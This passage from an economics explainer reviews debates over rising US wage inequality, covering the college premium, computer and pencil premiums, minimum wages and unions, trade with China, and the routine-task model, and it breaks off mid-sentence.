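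A modified version of the model adds a term for the share of work that goes to each group. In this version, high-school graduates' wages can fall when technology moves work from them to college graduates. Goldin and Katz let this share vary. Acemoglu and Autor find the approach workable but object that it has no clear foundation, since the model does not describe what the work consists of or why it would move. They instead modeled the tasks themselves.

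The college premium also explains less of the growth in inequality than it once did. Autor and colleagues estimate that rising returns to education account for 75 percent of the growth in hourly wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 percent between 2000 and 2017. Much of the later growth was among college graduates. In 1980 an additional year of college raised pay by 8 log points and a year of postgraduate study by 7. By 2017 the figures were 14 and 18, a difference that a model with a single group of graduates cannot show.

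### When and why did demand slow down?

In Bengali and colleagues' data, college graduates earned about 67 to 80 percent more than high-school graduates in every year after 2000, and this gap narrowed slightly before the pandemic. Economists disagree about when the demand for college graduates began to slow, and the date matters because it limits the possible causes.

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2014 and 2016 that the turn came around 2000, which they called a "great reversal." In their account, businesses needed many graduates while building and installing computer systems. Once the systems were in place, investment slowed and so did demand for graduates. American investment in computers and software fell steeply as a share of the economy after 1999, which fits this timing well.

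Autor thinks they have the wrong date. He argues that the number of graduates began to grow faster after 2004, which alone would have slowed the premium's growth. He estimates that the premium rose by 1.65 log points between 2004 and 2012, but would have risen by 5.47 if supply had kept growing at its earlier pace. Without that surge in supply, he suggests, it would have been harder to argue that demand had slowed in the 2000s. He also argues that, after he removes the effect of supply, the slowdown in demand starts abruptly in 1992, and little changes around 2000.

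An earlier date is hard to reconcile with the great reversal, and equally hard to reconcile with the view that computers raise the demand for graduates, because computer investment was booming in the 1990s and productivity was growing strongly. Autor has no explanation of his own and says we should be "deeply puzzled." He allows that Beaudry, Green and Sand may be right that the technology had matured, but if so, it must have begun maturing about ten years earlier than they think.

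His date also depends on holding σ at 1.59 after 1992. Bengali and colleagues let σ change as well, using data from 1961 to 2023. They divided workers into 16 groups by age and sex, because women had come to make up about half of all college-educated workers. Their estimates for 1961–1996 overpredict the premium in 2023 by about 25 log points. When they estimate the later years separately, σ rises from about 2.5 to 6.0, and the demand trend falls from 2.0 log points a year to 0.5.

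With a higher σ, each new class of graduates lowers the premium less than before. But graduates also lose some of the extra pay they had received for being scarce, and college labor was scarcer than high-school labor until about 2018. Bengali and colleagues count both the higher σ and the slower trend as changes in demand. They conclude that demand was the main reason for the stagnation, and kept this conclusion in their July 2025 revision.

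They see a gradual change. In their preferred model, demand adds less to the premium each year from about the mid-1980s and starts to reduce it around 2010. They and Autor disagree about the timing partly because their methods differ. Autor looked for a kink and found one in 1992, while they fitted a smooth curve, which makes even a sudden change look gradual.

The flexibility that lets Bengali and colleagues' model fit all six decades also leads to estimates implying that, by the end of the period, having more graduates raises the premium. That makes no sense in a race between supply and demand. The researchers are wary of this result, and their estimates from shorter stretches of data do not show it. The simplest version of the equation, with one observation a year and a straight trend, does much worse, accounting for under 2 percent of the variation in the premium between 1997 and 2023.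 The premium varied less in those years, but the supply of graduates was still growing, and its estimated effect on the premium is too small to distinguish from zero.

All these estimates of demand are based on pay. Bengali and colleagues also counted online job advertisements and found that, since 2010, employers have asked for a college degree less often relative to a high-school diploma. This is more direct evidence that demand for graduates has weakened, although the advertisement data start too late to show whether the slowdown began in 1992 or 2000.

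## Computers as the cause of rising wage inequality in the 1980s

Katz and Murphy inferred from pay and employment that demand for graduates was rising, but they only suspected that technology was the cause. Other economists blamed computers specifically. Acemoglu (2000) wrote in *Technical Change, Inequality, and The Labor Market* that by the end of the 1990s most economists agreed that new technology favors skilled workers and widens pay gaps. He added that many commentators thought computers had directly caused the rise in inequality.

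### From an unexplained trend to the computer

Economists first linked computers to rising wage inequality because personal computers spread through American offices in the 1980s, just as graduates' pay advantage was growing. In *The Impact of Technological Change on Low Wage Workers*, Card and DiNardo (2005) describe how economists moved from this coincidence to a causal explanation by attributing to technology any changes in pay they could not trace to labor supply.

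Card and DiNardo call this a forensic approach, because it starts from an effect and looks for its cause. Ruling out other causes is convincing only if every plausible cause has been considered. Any error in the model also becomes part of the unexplained change, which is attributed to technology. For example, John Bound and George Johnson treated men and women as different kinds of labor. Women's employment and pay both rose relative to men's in the 1980s, so the model implied that technology had raised the demand for women's labor. A decline in discrimination could also have caused both increases, and Bound and Johnson acknowledged that other explanations were possible.

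The computer explanation also requires demand for graduates to have grown faster than before. If it had been growing at the same rate for decades, as in Katz and Murphy's regression, the computer was only the latest in a long series of inventions that favored graduates. Acemoglu thought that demand probably had accelerated, because the return to schooling rose even though the number of educated workers was growing unusually fast. But he doubted there had been a technological revolution, since productivity was growing slowly. He suggested instead that the large supply of graduates had made it more profitable to invent things for them to use.

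### Krueger's computer premium

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991), the Princeton economist Alan Krueger tried to measure the effect of the technology itself, using two rounds of the Current Population Survey that asked people whether they used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 37 percent in 1989. Among college graduates it rose from 42 to 58 percent, and among high-school graduates from 19 to 29 percent.

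Computer users earned much more than other workers, but the gap shrank as Krueger compared people who were more alike. The table gives the results for 1989.

| Characteristics held constant | Extra pay of computer users |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4 percent |
| Education, experience, sex, race, union membership and other personal traits | 20.6 percent |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 17.6 percent |
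| The same, but with 44 narrower occupations | 13.9 percent |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 11.4 percent |

Krueger settled on a wage gap of 10 to 15 percent between workers who used a computer on the job and similar workers who didn't. He was unsure whether to hold occupation constant, because learning to use a computer might get someone into a better-paid occupation. But the gap shrank with each control he added, and it might have shrunk further if the survey had recorded more about people.

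Employers may have given computers to workers who would have earned more anyway, and Krueger tested for this in several ways. Compared with people who did not use a computer, those who used one only at home earned about 7 log points more, and those who used one only at work earned about 18 log points more. If computer use were only a sign of ability, the two figures should have been closer. Among secretaries, who all do roughly the same job, computer users earned about 9 percent more than non-users in 1989.

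Krueger also used a survey of young high-school graduates that recorded their grades and test scores. Their computer premium was about 11 log points, and it hardly changed when he held grades, test scores and parents' education constant. But the test scores were evidently a poor control for whatever employers were paying for, because workers with higher scores earned slightly less than others in this sample.

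Krueger's most direct evidence came from telephoning temporary employment agencies, 83 of which answered at least some of his questions. They reported typical pay of $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them. Many agencies also paid to train secretaries who were free to leave afterward. This is good evidence that some employers paid for computer skills, but it is weak evidence about managers or engineers. Another result suggested that well-paid people were more likely to use computers in the first place. The best-paid computer task in the 1989 survey was e-mail, which Krueger thought was probably because senior executives used it.

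Krueger then calculated how much computers had contributed to the rising return to education. Educated workers were more likely to use computers, so some of the apparent reward for schooling could be a reward for using a computer. An extra year of schooling raised pay by 7.6 log points in 1984 and 8.6 in 1989, an increase of 1.02 points before rounding. When Krueger compared people with the same computer use, the increase was only 0.64 points, so computers accounted for 37 percent of the 1.02-point increase. When he let the computer premium vary with education, the share was 50 percent. He concluded that computers explained one-third to one-half of the increase. The second method also attributed 127 percent of the increase among women to computers, which suggests that these shares are not very precise.

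Critics asked why productivity had grown so slowly if computers were changing the wage structure. Krueger replied that the effect could be too small to notice. If computers made their users 10 to 15 percent more productive, and 35 percent of workers used one, average productivity would rise by 3.5 to 5.3 percent, spread over a decade or more. Slow productivity growth is therefore weak evidence for or against his explanation.

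### The pencil premium

The most famous challenge to Krueger's estimate is DiNardo and Pischke's *The returns to computer use revisited* (1997), which used three large German surveys covering many of the tools people used at work. German computer users had a pay advantage very similar to that of American ones, but people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils also earned considerably more than people who did not.

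Computer users may earn more because better-paid jobs tend to involve computers, rather than because employers pay extra for computer skills. Pencil users also earn more, but hardly anyone thinks that employers pay extra for skill with a pencil. They earn more because better-paid jobs tend to involve writing. Suppose a company pays its analysts $30 an hour and its porters $20, and then puts a computer on every analyst's desk without changing anyone's pay. A survey of these workers would show that computer users earn 50 percent more. Holding education and experience constant would reduce this gap, but some of it would remain if analysts also differed from porters in ways the survey did not record.

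The pencil result shows that Krueger's method can produce a large premium where there is probably no real effect. The true computer premium was not necessarily zero, but his method can't establish its size. His estimate that computers explained one-third to one-half of the rising return to education has the same problem, since he calculated it from that premium.

The broader hypothesis survived because it never depended on a premium for computer users. Card and DiNardo quote David Autor and Lawrence Katz's remark that such a premium is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for computers to have changed the wage structure. For example, a secretary's computer might make her boss more productive and raise only the boss's pay. Krueger had mentioned this possibility but left it out of his calculations. Computers could also raise the demand for analysts, including those who rarely used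 a computer.

The economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener later used a newer round of the German data in *The returns to pencil use revisited* and found that the pencil premium had disappeared by 1998–99. The journal version, *Returns to pencil use revisited*, adds that the spread of computers, but not of pencils, shifted occupations away from routine work and toward analytical and interactive work. This is better evidence that computers changed jobs, because it concerns what people did at work and not just what they earned.

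### Card and DiNardo's puzzles

In a 2002 paper, Card and DiNardo asked what else should have happened if computers had caused the rise in inequality. They started with the 1990s, when wage inequality stabilized even though computers kept improving and businesses kept buying them. The slower growth of the college premium after 1992 was hard to explain for the same reason.

Timing is another problem for the computer explanation. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, found that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 had occurred in the early 1980s, and argues that this was too early for computers to be the main cause. By Krueger's figures, fewer than 10 percent of workplaces had personal computers in 1984, but a quarter of workers already used a computer of some kind, including terminals connected to mainframes. The timing is therefore strong evidence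 against the personal computer as the main cause, but weaker evidence against computers in general.

Computers also do not easily explain the change in women's pay. Women earned less than men on average, so a technology that favored highly paid workers should have left them further behind, but they gained on men throughout the 1980s. Greater computer use could have helped them, since women used computers more than men did and their lead grew from about 8 to 11 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. But at Krueger's estimated wage premium for computer use, that increase would raise women's relative pay by less than one log point, far too little to explain what Card and DiNardo call a dramatic rise.

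They also argued that computers should have widened the wage gap between black and white workers, since black workers used them less, but that the gap had stayed fairly stable. This objection is weaker, because whether the gap was stable depends on the years and workers compared. In Krueger's regressions, the gap between otherwise similar black and white workers widened from about 11 to 14 log points between 1984 and 1989, and computer use accounted for roughly a third of the increase.

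The age pattern is harder to explain away. The table shows the college premium in log points, as Card and the economist Thomas Lemieux estimated it.

| Age | 1979–81 | 1989–91 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 | 11.1 | 33.1 | +22.0 |
| 31–35 | 18.0 | 41.0 | +23.0 |
| 36–40 | 26.5 | 39.2 | +12.7 |
| 46–50 | 33.6 | 38.1 | +4.5 |
| 51–55 | 34.9 | 35.7 | +0.8 |
| 56–60 | 35.5 | 46.1 | +10.6 |

The wage premium for graduates rose most among people aged 26 to 35 and hardly at all among those in their early fifties, though the oldest group did not fit this pattern. But Krueger had found that computer use grew fastest among middle-aged workers. If computers had raised the demand for graduates of every age, the premium should have risen more evenly.

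Card and Lemieux attributed much of this pattern to the supply of graduates. In their model, a 28-year-old graduate is an imperfect substitute for a 50-year-old one, so a generation's pay depends partly on how many of its members went to college. When the share of graduates stops growing from one generation to the next, the college premium rises first among the young and reaches older workers as that generation ages. The model also fit data from Britain and Canada well. It resembles Smith and Welch's argument in the 1970s that young graduates were suffering because their generation was crowded. The model supports the education side of the race between education and technology, and it gives no special role to computers.

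Card and DiNardo note that the wage gap between high-school dropouts and high-school graduates stayed almost constant. If technology favored more education at every level, dropouts should have fallen further behind.

### The minimum wage and the decline of unions

Several economists thought that changes in policy and institutions explained more of the rise in inequality than computers did. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990, while prices rose by more than 40 percent. Union membership was also shrinking. Unions tend to raise pay for low and middle earners and to narrow pay gaps among their members. The narrower gaps appear even in Krueger's data, where computer users earned 20.4 percent more than other workers in non-union jobs but only 7.8 percent more in union jobs.

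DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, estimated what the 1988 wage distribution would have looked like if the minimum wage and union membership had stayed at their 1979 levels. To adjust for unions, they gave union members in the 1988 data more weight, so that their share matched the 1979 figure, and then measured inequality again. They did this across the whole distribution to see where each change mattered. The falling minimum wage mattered most for women, and the decline of unions mattered most for men. Supply and demand also mattered, but the working-paper version concluded that labor market institutions like these were just as important.

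David Lee went further in 1999, using differences between states to estimate how inequality would have changed if the federal minimum wage had kept up with inflation. The federal minimum is the same across the country, but some states have much higher wages than others. As inflation eroded the minimum, pay at the bottom should have fallen furthest behind the median in low-wage states, where the most workers earned close to the minimum. Card and DiNardo report that Lee found almost no growth in inequality in the 1980s after allowing for the minimum wage, as long as men and women were counted together.

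Counting men and women together matters because women's pay was catching up with men's, which reduced overall inequality. Even without adjusting for the minimum wage, inequality among all workers rose only modestly in the 1980s, according to Card and DiNardo. It rose rapidly among men and among women taken separately. Economists who estimated separate models for the two sexes therefore had a larger increase to explain, and gave less attention to whether changes in women's work affected men's pay.

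Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to U.S. Wage Inequality*, found two problems with Lee's method. First, states differ in how unequal their wages are for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage. Second, Lee compared the distance between low wages and each state's median wage with the distance between the minimum wage and the same median, so an error in measuring the median affects both distances. If a survey puts a state's median at $11 when it is really $10, both distances grow by $1. Such errors can make the two distances move together even if the minimum wage has no effect.

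Autor, Manning and Smith corrected for both problems and added later years. They still found that the minimum wage reduced inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution, but by much less than Lee had estimated, and by very little among men. They concluded that most of the rise in lower-half inequality after 1980 had other causes.

Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, a later study of the years from 1979 to 2017, estimated a larger role for unions and the minimum wage by including their indirect effects on other workers' pay. An employer who fears a union may raise pay to keep it out, and including this threat doubled the estimated contribution of union decline to the growth in inequality among men. An employer may also raise the pay of workers just above the minimum when the minimum rises. With these spillovers included, the declining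 minimum wage explained two-thirds of the increase in inequality in the lower part of women's wage distribution.

Much therefore depends on whether the spillovers are real. Autor, Manning and Smith also found that wages above the minimum rose when the minimum did, but could not rule out that this came from errors in the wages people reported. If someone who earns exactly the minimum reports slightly more, an increase in the minimum will seem to have raised the pay of someone already above it.

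*Labor market institutions and wage inequality*, a study of eleven OECD countries, found that changes in institutions could account for much of the change in inequality among men between 1973 and 1998. Inequality was lower where unions were larger, minimum wages higher and unemployment benefits more generous. This makes it less likely that the American findings are a coincidence, although the effects of these policies are hard to separate because countries may have changed several at once.

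### A more experienced and educated workforce

Many supporters of the computer explanation also relied on a large rise in residual inequality, which is inequality among people with the same education, experience and sex. They took this rise as a sign that employers were paying more for skills that surveys do not record. In 2006 Lemieux argued that much of the rise between 1973 and 2003 came from changes in who was working.

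Pay varies more among older workers and college graduates than among young high-school graduates. As the workforce becomes older and more educated, residual inequality rises even if pay becomes no more unequal within any group. Suppose the variance of log pay, a measure of how spread out pay is, is 0.10 among young high-school graduates and 0.25 among older college graduates. If the older graduates make up 20 percent of workers, the average variance is 0.13. If their share grows to 40 percent and the variance within each group stays the same, the average rises to 0.16.

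Lemieux also showed that one commonly used part of the Current Population Survey exaggerated the trend because it measured hourly pay badly. He concluded that the size and timing of the remaining increase gave little support to the idea of a general rise in the demand for skill. But his argument was about residual inequality, so it did not explain why the college premium had grown.

### The reply from Autor, Katz and Kearney

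Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) called these critics revisionists in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*. According to the paper, the revisionists thought that inequality rose in a single episode in the early 1980s, mainly because the minimum wage fell, and that much of the later growth merely reflected the changing workforce. The three economists tested these claims on data from 1963 to 2005 and found little support for them.

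Their main argument was that overall inequality looked stable in the 1990s because the two halves of the distribution were moving in opposite directions. The 50/10 ratio rose sharply in the early 1980s and then leveled off or fell. The 90/50 ratio had risen steadily since 1980, even after they adjusted for Lemieux's changes in the workforce. They argued that the minimum wage could not plausibly explain the growth in inequality, since most of it was above the median, where very few people are paid anywhere near the minimum.

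This reply is stronger for the whole period than for the 1980s. In the Economic Policy Institute's figures, the 50/10 ratio rose sharply from 1979 to 1987, then fell back almost to its 1979 level by 2025. The revisionists therefore had a good explanation for much of what happened in the 1980s, when people first blamed computers, but it works much less well for the long rise in pay at the top.

The reply also did not restore the original computer hypothesis, which still could not explain the slowdown in demand for graduates in the early 1990s. Autor and colleagues proposed a modified version, in which computers mainly replace people in middle-paid routine jobs. Computers then need not widen the gap between the middle and the bottom, so the way the 50/10 ratio behaved after the 1980s is no longer a problem. But they had fitted the new version to facts that the old one could not explain, so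 those facts cannot count as a test of it.

### Technology or bargaining power?

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates stronger unions, rejects the technology explanation almost entirely. In a report on AI, it says the claim that computers caused the rise in inequality from the 1980s to the mid-2000s "has not stood the test of time." It blames policies that weakened workers' bargaining power, including poor protection for union organizing, long freezes in the minimum wage, and tolerance of high unemployment.

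The institute mainly objects to the canonical model's assumption that the labor market is perfectly competitive. Under that assumption, any rise in graduates' relative pay that supply cannot explain must come from demand, and technology is the natural explanation. But changing jobs is difficult, because workers have to search for openings, rearrange childcare and sometimes switch health insurance. This gives employers some power to hold pay down. A range of wages is then possible at the same level of employment, and unions and the law partly determine where pay falls within that range. The institute points out that large increases in minimum wages often have no significant effect on employment, which is hard to explain with a simple competitive model.

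This is a good reason not to treat every unexplained change in pay as a change in demand. However, it shows only that institutions could have had large effects, not that they did. The studies of unions and the minimum wage found such effects mainly among lower-paid workers and men who might have belonged to unions. Unions and the minimum wage do not explain as easily why people with postgraduate degrees came to earn so much more than other college graduates.

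The institute also points to the late 1990s, when unemployment was low and most workers' pay grew well even as the internet spread and productivity growth accelerated. This is good evidence that rapid technological change need not hold down ordinary workers' pay. But average pay can rise while gaps widen, and the 90/50 ratio was still growing in those years.

Acemoglu had taken a middle position. He thought that institutions and trade had both interacted with technology and amplified its effects, but that neither could be the main cause by itself. For example, new technology may have weakened unions' bargaining power or made it easier for firms to employ mostly skilled workers. If he is right, some of the increase in inequality that DiNardo and colleagues attributed to union decline was also an effect of technology, and there may be no clear way to divide it between the two.

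## Trade as a minor cause of inequality

In the early 1990s, trade with poorer countries was the main alternative to technology as an explanation for rising American inequality. Manufactured imports from Asia and Latin America were growing while the pay of men without degrees was falling. By 2000 most economists had concluded that trade had played only a small part. Chinese imports then grew far beyond anything in their data and did lasting damage to some American towns.

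### How imports can lower wages

The case against trade as a major cause of inequality rested on a theorem that Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson published in 1941. Lawrence and Slaughter (1993) explain it in *International Trade and American Wages in the 1980s* with the example of a country that makes software, which takes mostly skilled labor, and textiles, which take mostly unskilled labor. If cheap foreign textiles raise the price of software relative to textiles, software firms expand and textile firms shrink, but the textile firms release more unskilled workers than the software firms want at current wages. Unskilled wages then fall and skilled wages rise until firms in both industries choose to employ more unskilled workers for each skilled one.

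Krugman (2008), in *Trade and Wages, Reconsidered*, writes the link between prices and wages as an equation. In simpler notation, it is

p = (θ₁ − θ₂) × w

Here p is the percentage change in the price of software relative to textiles, and w is the percentage change in skilled workers' pay relative to unskilled workers'. θ₁ is the share of software's cost that goes to skilled workers' pay, and θ₂ is the same share for textiles. If θ₁ is 2/3 and θ₂ is 1/3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of software raises skilled workers' relative pay by 3 percent.

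If trade was the main cause of rising inequality, imports had to be large enough to affect wages, labor-intensive goods had to become relatively cheaper, and most industries had to use fewer skilled workers relative to unskilled ones.

### The evidence of the 1990s

Imports from poor countries were small. In *Trade, Jobs and Wages*, Krugman and Lawrence (1994) reported that non-oil imports from countries with wages below half the American level were 2.8 percent of GDP in 1990, up from 2.2 percent in 1960, when Japan and most of Europe still counted as low-wage countries.

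Several economists estimated trade's effect on wages by estimating how much labor it would have taken to make the imports at home, subtracting the labor that went into exports, and treating the difference as an addition to the labor supply. For example, if trade was equivalent to having 2 percent more high-school graduates, college graduates' relative pay would rise by about 1.4 percent with Katz and Murphy's σ of 1.41.

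*On the Labor Market Effects of Immigration and Trade* (Borjas, Freeman and Katz, 1992) used this approach and attributed 15 to 25 percent of the 11-point rise in the college premium between 1980 and 1985 to the growing trade deficit. The effect faded as the deficit shrank later in the decade. Krugman's 2008 paper lists four estimates of how much trade with developing countries alone had raised skilled workers' relative pay. The lowest was 1.4 percentage points, from *How Much Do Immigration and Trade Affect Labor Market Outcomes?* (Borjas, Freeman and Katz, 1997). Krugman and Robert Lawrence had each estimated 3 points, and William Cline 7.

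Lawrence and Slaughter preferred to look at prices, since the threat of imports can push wages down even if few goods arrive. They found no sign that labor-intensive goods had become relatively cheaper in the 1980s. Sachs and Shatz (1994) did find a change in the predicted direction, though not a dramatic one. But prices were a poor test, because the changes that mattered could be too small to detect. With the cost shares above, a change of only 4 percent in relative prices could have produced the whole 12 percent rise in college graduates' relative pay between 1980 and 1988. Krugman (1995) acknowledged that the price change his model implied, about 1 percent, was well within measurement error.

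The best evidence against trade as a major cause of inequality came from hiring. When skilled workers become more expensive, employers should use fewer of them, but Lawrence and Slaughter found that only about a tenth of manufacturing industries did. Most hired more office staff and managers for each production worker, even as the pay gap between the two groups grew. In *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing*, Berman, Bound and Griliches (1994) found that most of the shift toward skilled workers happened within the 450 industries they studied, and attributed it chiefly to labor-saving technology.

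One objection was that a company that moves its assembly line abroad and keeps its designers at home also ends up with a more skilled workforce, without any new technology. Lawrence and Slaughter replied that foreign materials were only 8 percent of what manufacturers bought in 1987, and that bringing all the outsourced work home would have raised the number of production jobs by just 2.8 percent.

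Evidence from poor countries was another problem for the trade explanation. The same theorem predicts that trade will narrow pay gaps there, but Behar, in *The endogenous skill bias of technical change and wage inequality*, reports that inequality rose in 34 of the 40 developing countries with long enough records.

### Adrian Wood's dissent

Wood (1995), in *How Trade Hurt Unskilled Workers*, argued that trade with developing countries was the main cause of the decline in unskilled workers' economic position. He thought the usual estimates of trade's effect were far too low because they judged how many unskilled workers imports had replaced by the labor used in surviving American factories, when rich countries had stopped making the most labor-intensive goods they imported. According to Raghavan (1994), a press report on his book, he estimated that trade had cut the relative demand for unskilled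 labor in rich countries by about 25 percent by 1990, using a method that was admittedly part guesswork.

Borjas and colleagues tried a version of Wood's assumption in 1997 and got a larger effect. Krugman answered that once a country stops making a product, cheaper imports of it cannot push down wages there any further.

Few economists sided with Wood. Blanchflower and Slaughter report in *The Causes and Consequences of Changing Income Inequality*, a chapter from the late 1990s, that most labor and trade economists agreed on a relatively small role for trade, even though the two groups used very different methods. In *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect* (2018), Wood argues that they settled on technology mainly because they doubted the trade explanation, and that they had little direct evidence of what technology had done. Krugman and Lawrence were fairly open about this in 1994,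 when they called technological change, and especially computers, "a likely candidate."

### Unemployment in Europe and inequality in America

Pay gaps grew much less in Europe than in the United States, but European unemployment rose from under 3 percent in the early 1970s to more than 10 percent in the mid-1990s. Many economists suspected that America's growing pay gaps and Europe's rising unemployment had the same cause. If new technology had reduced the demand for unskilled workers everywhere, their wages would fall in America, where unions and the minimum wage were weak, and they would lose jobs in Europe, where wages could not fall as easily. Neary (2000) describes fairly wide agreement that common shocks had affected countries with different institutions, but no agreement on whether the shocks came from technology or trade.

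Krugman's 1995 model shows how much institutions could matter in theory. It treats the rich countries as one economy whose manufactured imports from newly industrializing countries equal 1.75 percent of its output. With rigid "European" wages, these imports replace unskilled workers equal to 0.82 percent of total employment. Export production also draws skilled workers equal to 0.41 percent of total employment away from the home market. Because production for the home market needs 1.5 unskilled workers for each skilled one, about another 0.6 percent of jobs are lost, and total employment falls by 1.43 percent. With flexible "American" wages, nobody loses a job, and skilled workers' relative pay rises by less than 3 percent. In both cases, trade explains only a fraction of the actual change in employment or relative pay.

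David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux tested the broader hypothesis by comparing the United States, Canada and France in the 1980s. If all three had suffered the same shock, the relative pay of less-skilled workers should have fallen most in the United States, and their relative employment most in France. Their relative pay did hold up best in France and worst in the United States, but their relative employment changed in much the same way in all three countries. The employment result contradicted the hypothesis, so Europe's high unemployment needed some other explanation.

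Evidence from Canada also casts doubt on the common shock. Lawrence and Slaughter cite a finding by Richard Freeman and Karen Needels that the college premium rose only slightly there in the 1980s, although Canadian employers could buy the same computers.

### The surge in Chinese imports

All four estimates on Krugman's list used data from 1995 or earlier. By 2006, manufactured imports from developing countries had roughly doubled relative to the American economy. Those from China grew from 0.24 percent of American GDP in 1990 to 2.13 percent in 2006. Chinese factory workers earned only about 3 percent as much as American ones, while those in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the exporters that had caused the earlier worry, had earned 25 percent as much in 1990.

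In 2008 Krugman was still unsure whether growing trade had widened pay gaps. Much of the growth was in computers and electronics, which are classified as skill-intensive in official data, so the standard calculation showed little extra harm to unskilled workers. He suspected that China was mostly doing the labor-intensive assembly, though he admitted that the evidence was fragmentary. If he was right, skill upgrading within American industries was no longer good evidence against trade as a cause of inequality.

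In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets. For the years 1990 to 2007, they compared places that made the goods China was starting to export with places that did not.

If Chinese furniture imports rise by $10 billion and 500,000 Americans make furniture, imports rise by $20,000 per furniture worker. Exposure then rises by $2,000 per worker in an area where 10 percent of workers make furniture, and by $200 where 1 percent do. But imports might have risen because Americans were buying more furniture of every kind, which would have helped American factories too. The three economists therefore relied on the growth in China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, which depended more on China's factories than on American demand.

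For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. In the example, it would fall by about 1.1 points more in the furniture area than in the other one. Unemployment rose in the exposed areas, and more people left the labor force. Weekly wages fell by about 0.75 percent per $1,000, with similar losses for workers with and without a college education. Chinese imports accounted for about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period.

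Other researchers followed individual workers. According to a VoxEU review of this work, Chinese imports reduced the career earnings of American and British workers who had started out in competing industries, and low-wage workers lost the most.

Critics have mostly questioned how far the local comparisons apply to the whole country. The comparisons measure how much worse exposed places did than the rest, so they leave out anything that helped every place equally, such as cheaper goods. Wood notes that in 2018 Robert Feenstra and colleagues found smaller losses of manufacturing jobs when they weighed imports from China against American exports to all countries. In the same year, Zhi Wang and colleagues took into account the American companies that had expanded because they could buy cheaper Chinese parts, and concluded that trade with China had raised employment overall.

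Autor, Dorn and Hanson extended their study in 2021. They found that employment and incomes in the exposed areas were still lower in 2019, about nine years after the import surge leveled off, and that many areas appeared worse off even after a generous allowance for cheaper goods. This finding is compatible with the critics' results, because the country as a whole could have gained jobs while these places lost them. But the critics' results make it risky to estimate a national total by adding up local losses.

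### What the 1990s economists got wrong

Krugman (2019), in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, still thought the estimates made around 1995 were probably right for the years they covered. Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, a reply to an earlier version of his argument, says that even those estimates were too high and that trade put no downward pressure on unskilled wages before the mid-1990s.

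According to Krugman, economists did not foresee how much trade would grow. Developing countries' manufactured exports eventually tripled as a share of the world economy. The models of the 1990s also left out trade deficits, but he estimates that the growing American deficit explains more than half of the roughly 20 percent fall in manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2005. He calls it "a major mistake" that economists studied broad classes of workers, such as people without degrees, without also looking at particular industries and towns.

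In a 1994 article, Krugman and Lawrence estimated that the trade deficit had eliminated about 700,000 manufacturing jobs in 1990. They assumed that everyone affected had found other work at about $5,000 a year less, which put the total loss at $3.5 billion, under 0.07 percent of national income. If a third of these people had instead stayed out of work and lost $30,000 a year each, the total would have been about $9.3 billion. That is still only 0.17 percent of national income, but it would be a disaster for a town where many of them lived.

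Economists would have missed the harm from trade even with a better forecast of imports. Lawrence and Evans (1996), in *Trade and Wages*, simulated a fivefold increase in manufactured imports from developing countries, enough to displace almost half of American manufacturing workers. This shock was far bigger than most of their colleagues had imagined, but they still did not foresee the harm that followed because their model placed every displaced worker in another job.

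None of this shows that trade was the main cause of inequality in the 1980s. The college premium rose fastest between 1980 and 2000 and stalled just as Chinese imports took off, the opposite of what we would expect if imports had been driving it. Wood later calculated that by 2011 trade with poorer countries had eliminated a net 12 million manufacturing jobs in rich countries, compared with an actual fall of 18 million between 1985 and 2014. But he calculated that it had raised the relative demand for college graduates by only 9 percent, less than half of the actual increase, most of which came before 2000.

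Wood warns that his calculation leaves out some effects of trade, including new technology that companies adopted because of foreign competition. He thinks nobody knows how much globalization has contributed to inequality.

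## Which tasks computers could not do

By 2000 most economists blamed technology for much of the rise in inequality, but they had not explained what computers do that makes employers want more graduates. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided jobs into tasks and asked which ones a computer could perform. Their model described the computers of its time well, but it also implied that only people could do certain tasks, many of which machines can now do.

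### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the task model, a job is a set of tasks, and a computer can take over some of them without replacing the worker. According to a government handbook that Autor and colleagues quote, most secretaries in 1976 typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, many people with the same job title were training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The three economists call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They also separate cognitive tasks from manual ones, which gives four categories.

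| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace people. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers make people more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

A task is routine in this sense if a programmer can write down all the rules for doing it. Calculating a payroll is routine, even though it takes more schooling than cleaning hotel rooms. Cleaning the rooms is repetitive but not routine. Autor points out that a cleaner has to judge that a soda can on the floor is probably trash, while a perfume bottle probably fell there by accident.

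The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks rests on an observation by the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance. Economists call this tacit knowledge. A conventional program only carries out its instructions, so the programmer has to specify every step and exception in advance. People therefore have to keep doing any task whose rules nobody can state.

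Autor and colleagues knew of two ways a machine could take over work from people without matching all their abilities. A factory can control its surroundings so tightly that the machine needs no judgment, as when a robot moves windshields into place on an assembly line. Or the machine may not need to do everything the worker did. Cash machines, for example, took over much of the bank teller's work without checking signatures or making polite conversation.

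### How cheaper computers change pay

The model expresses the economy's output as

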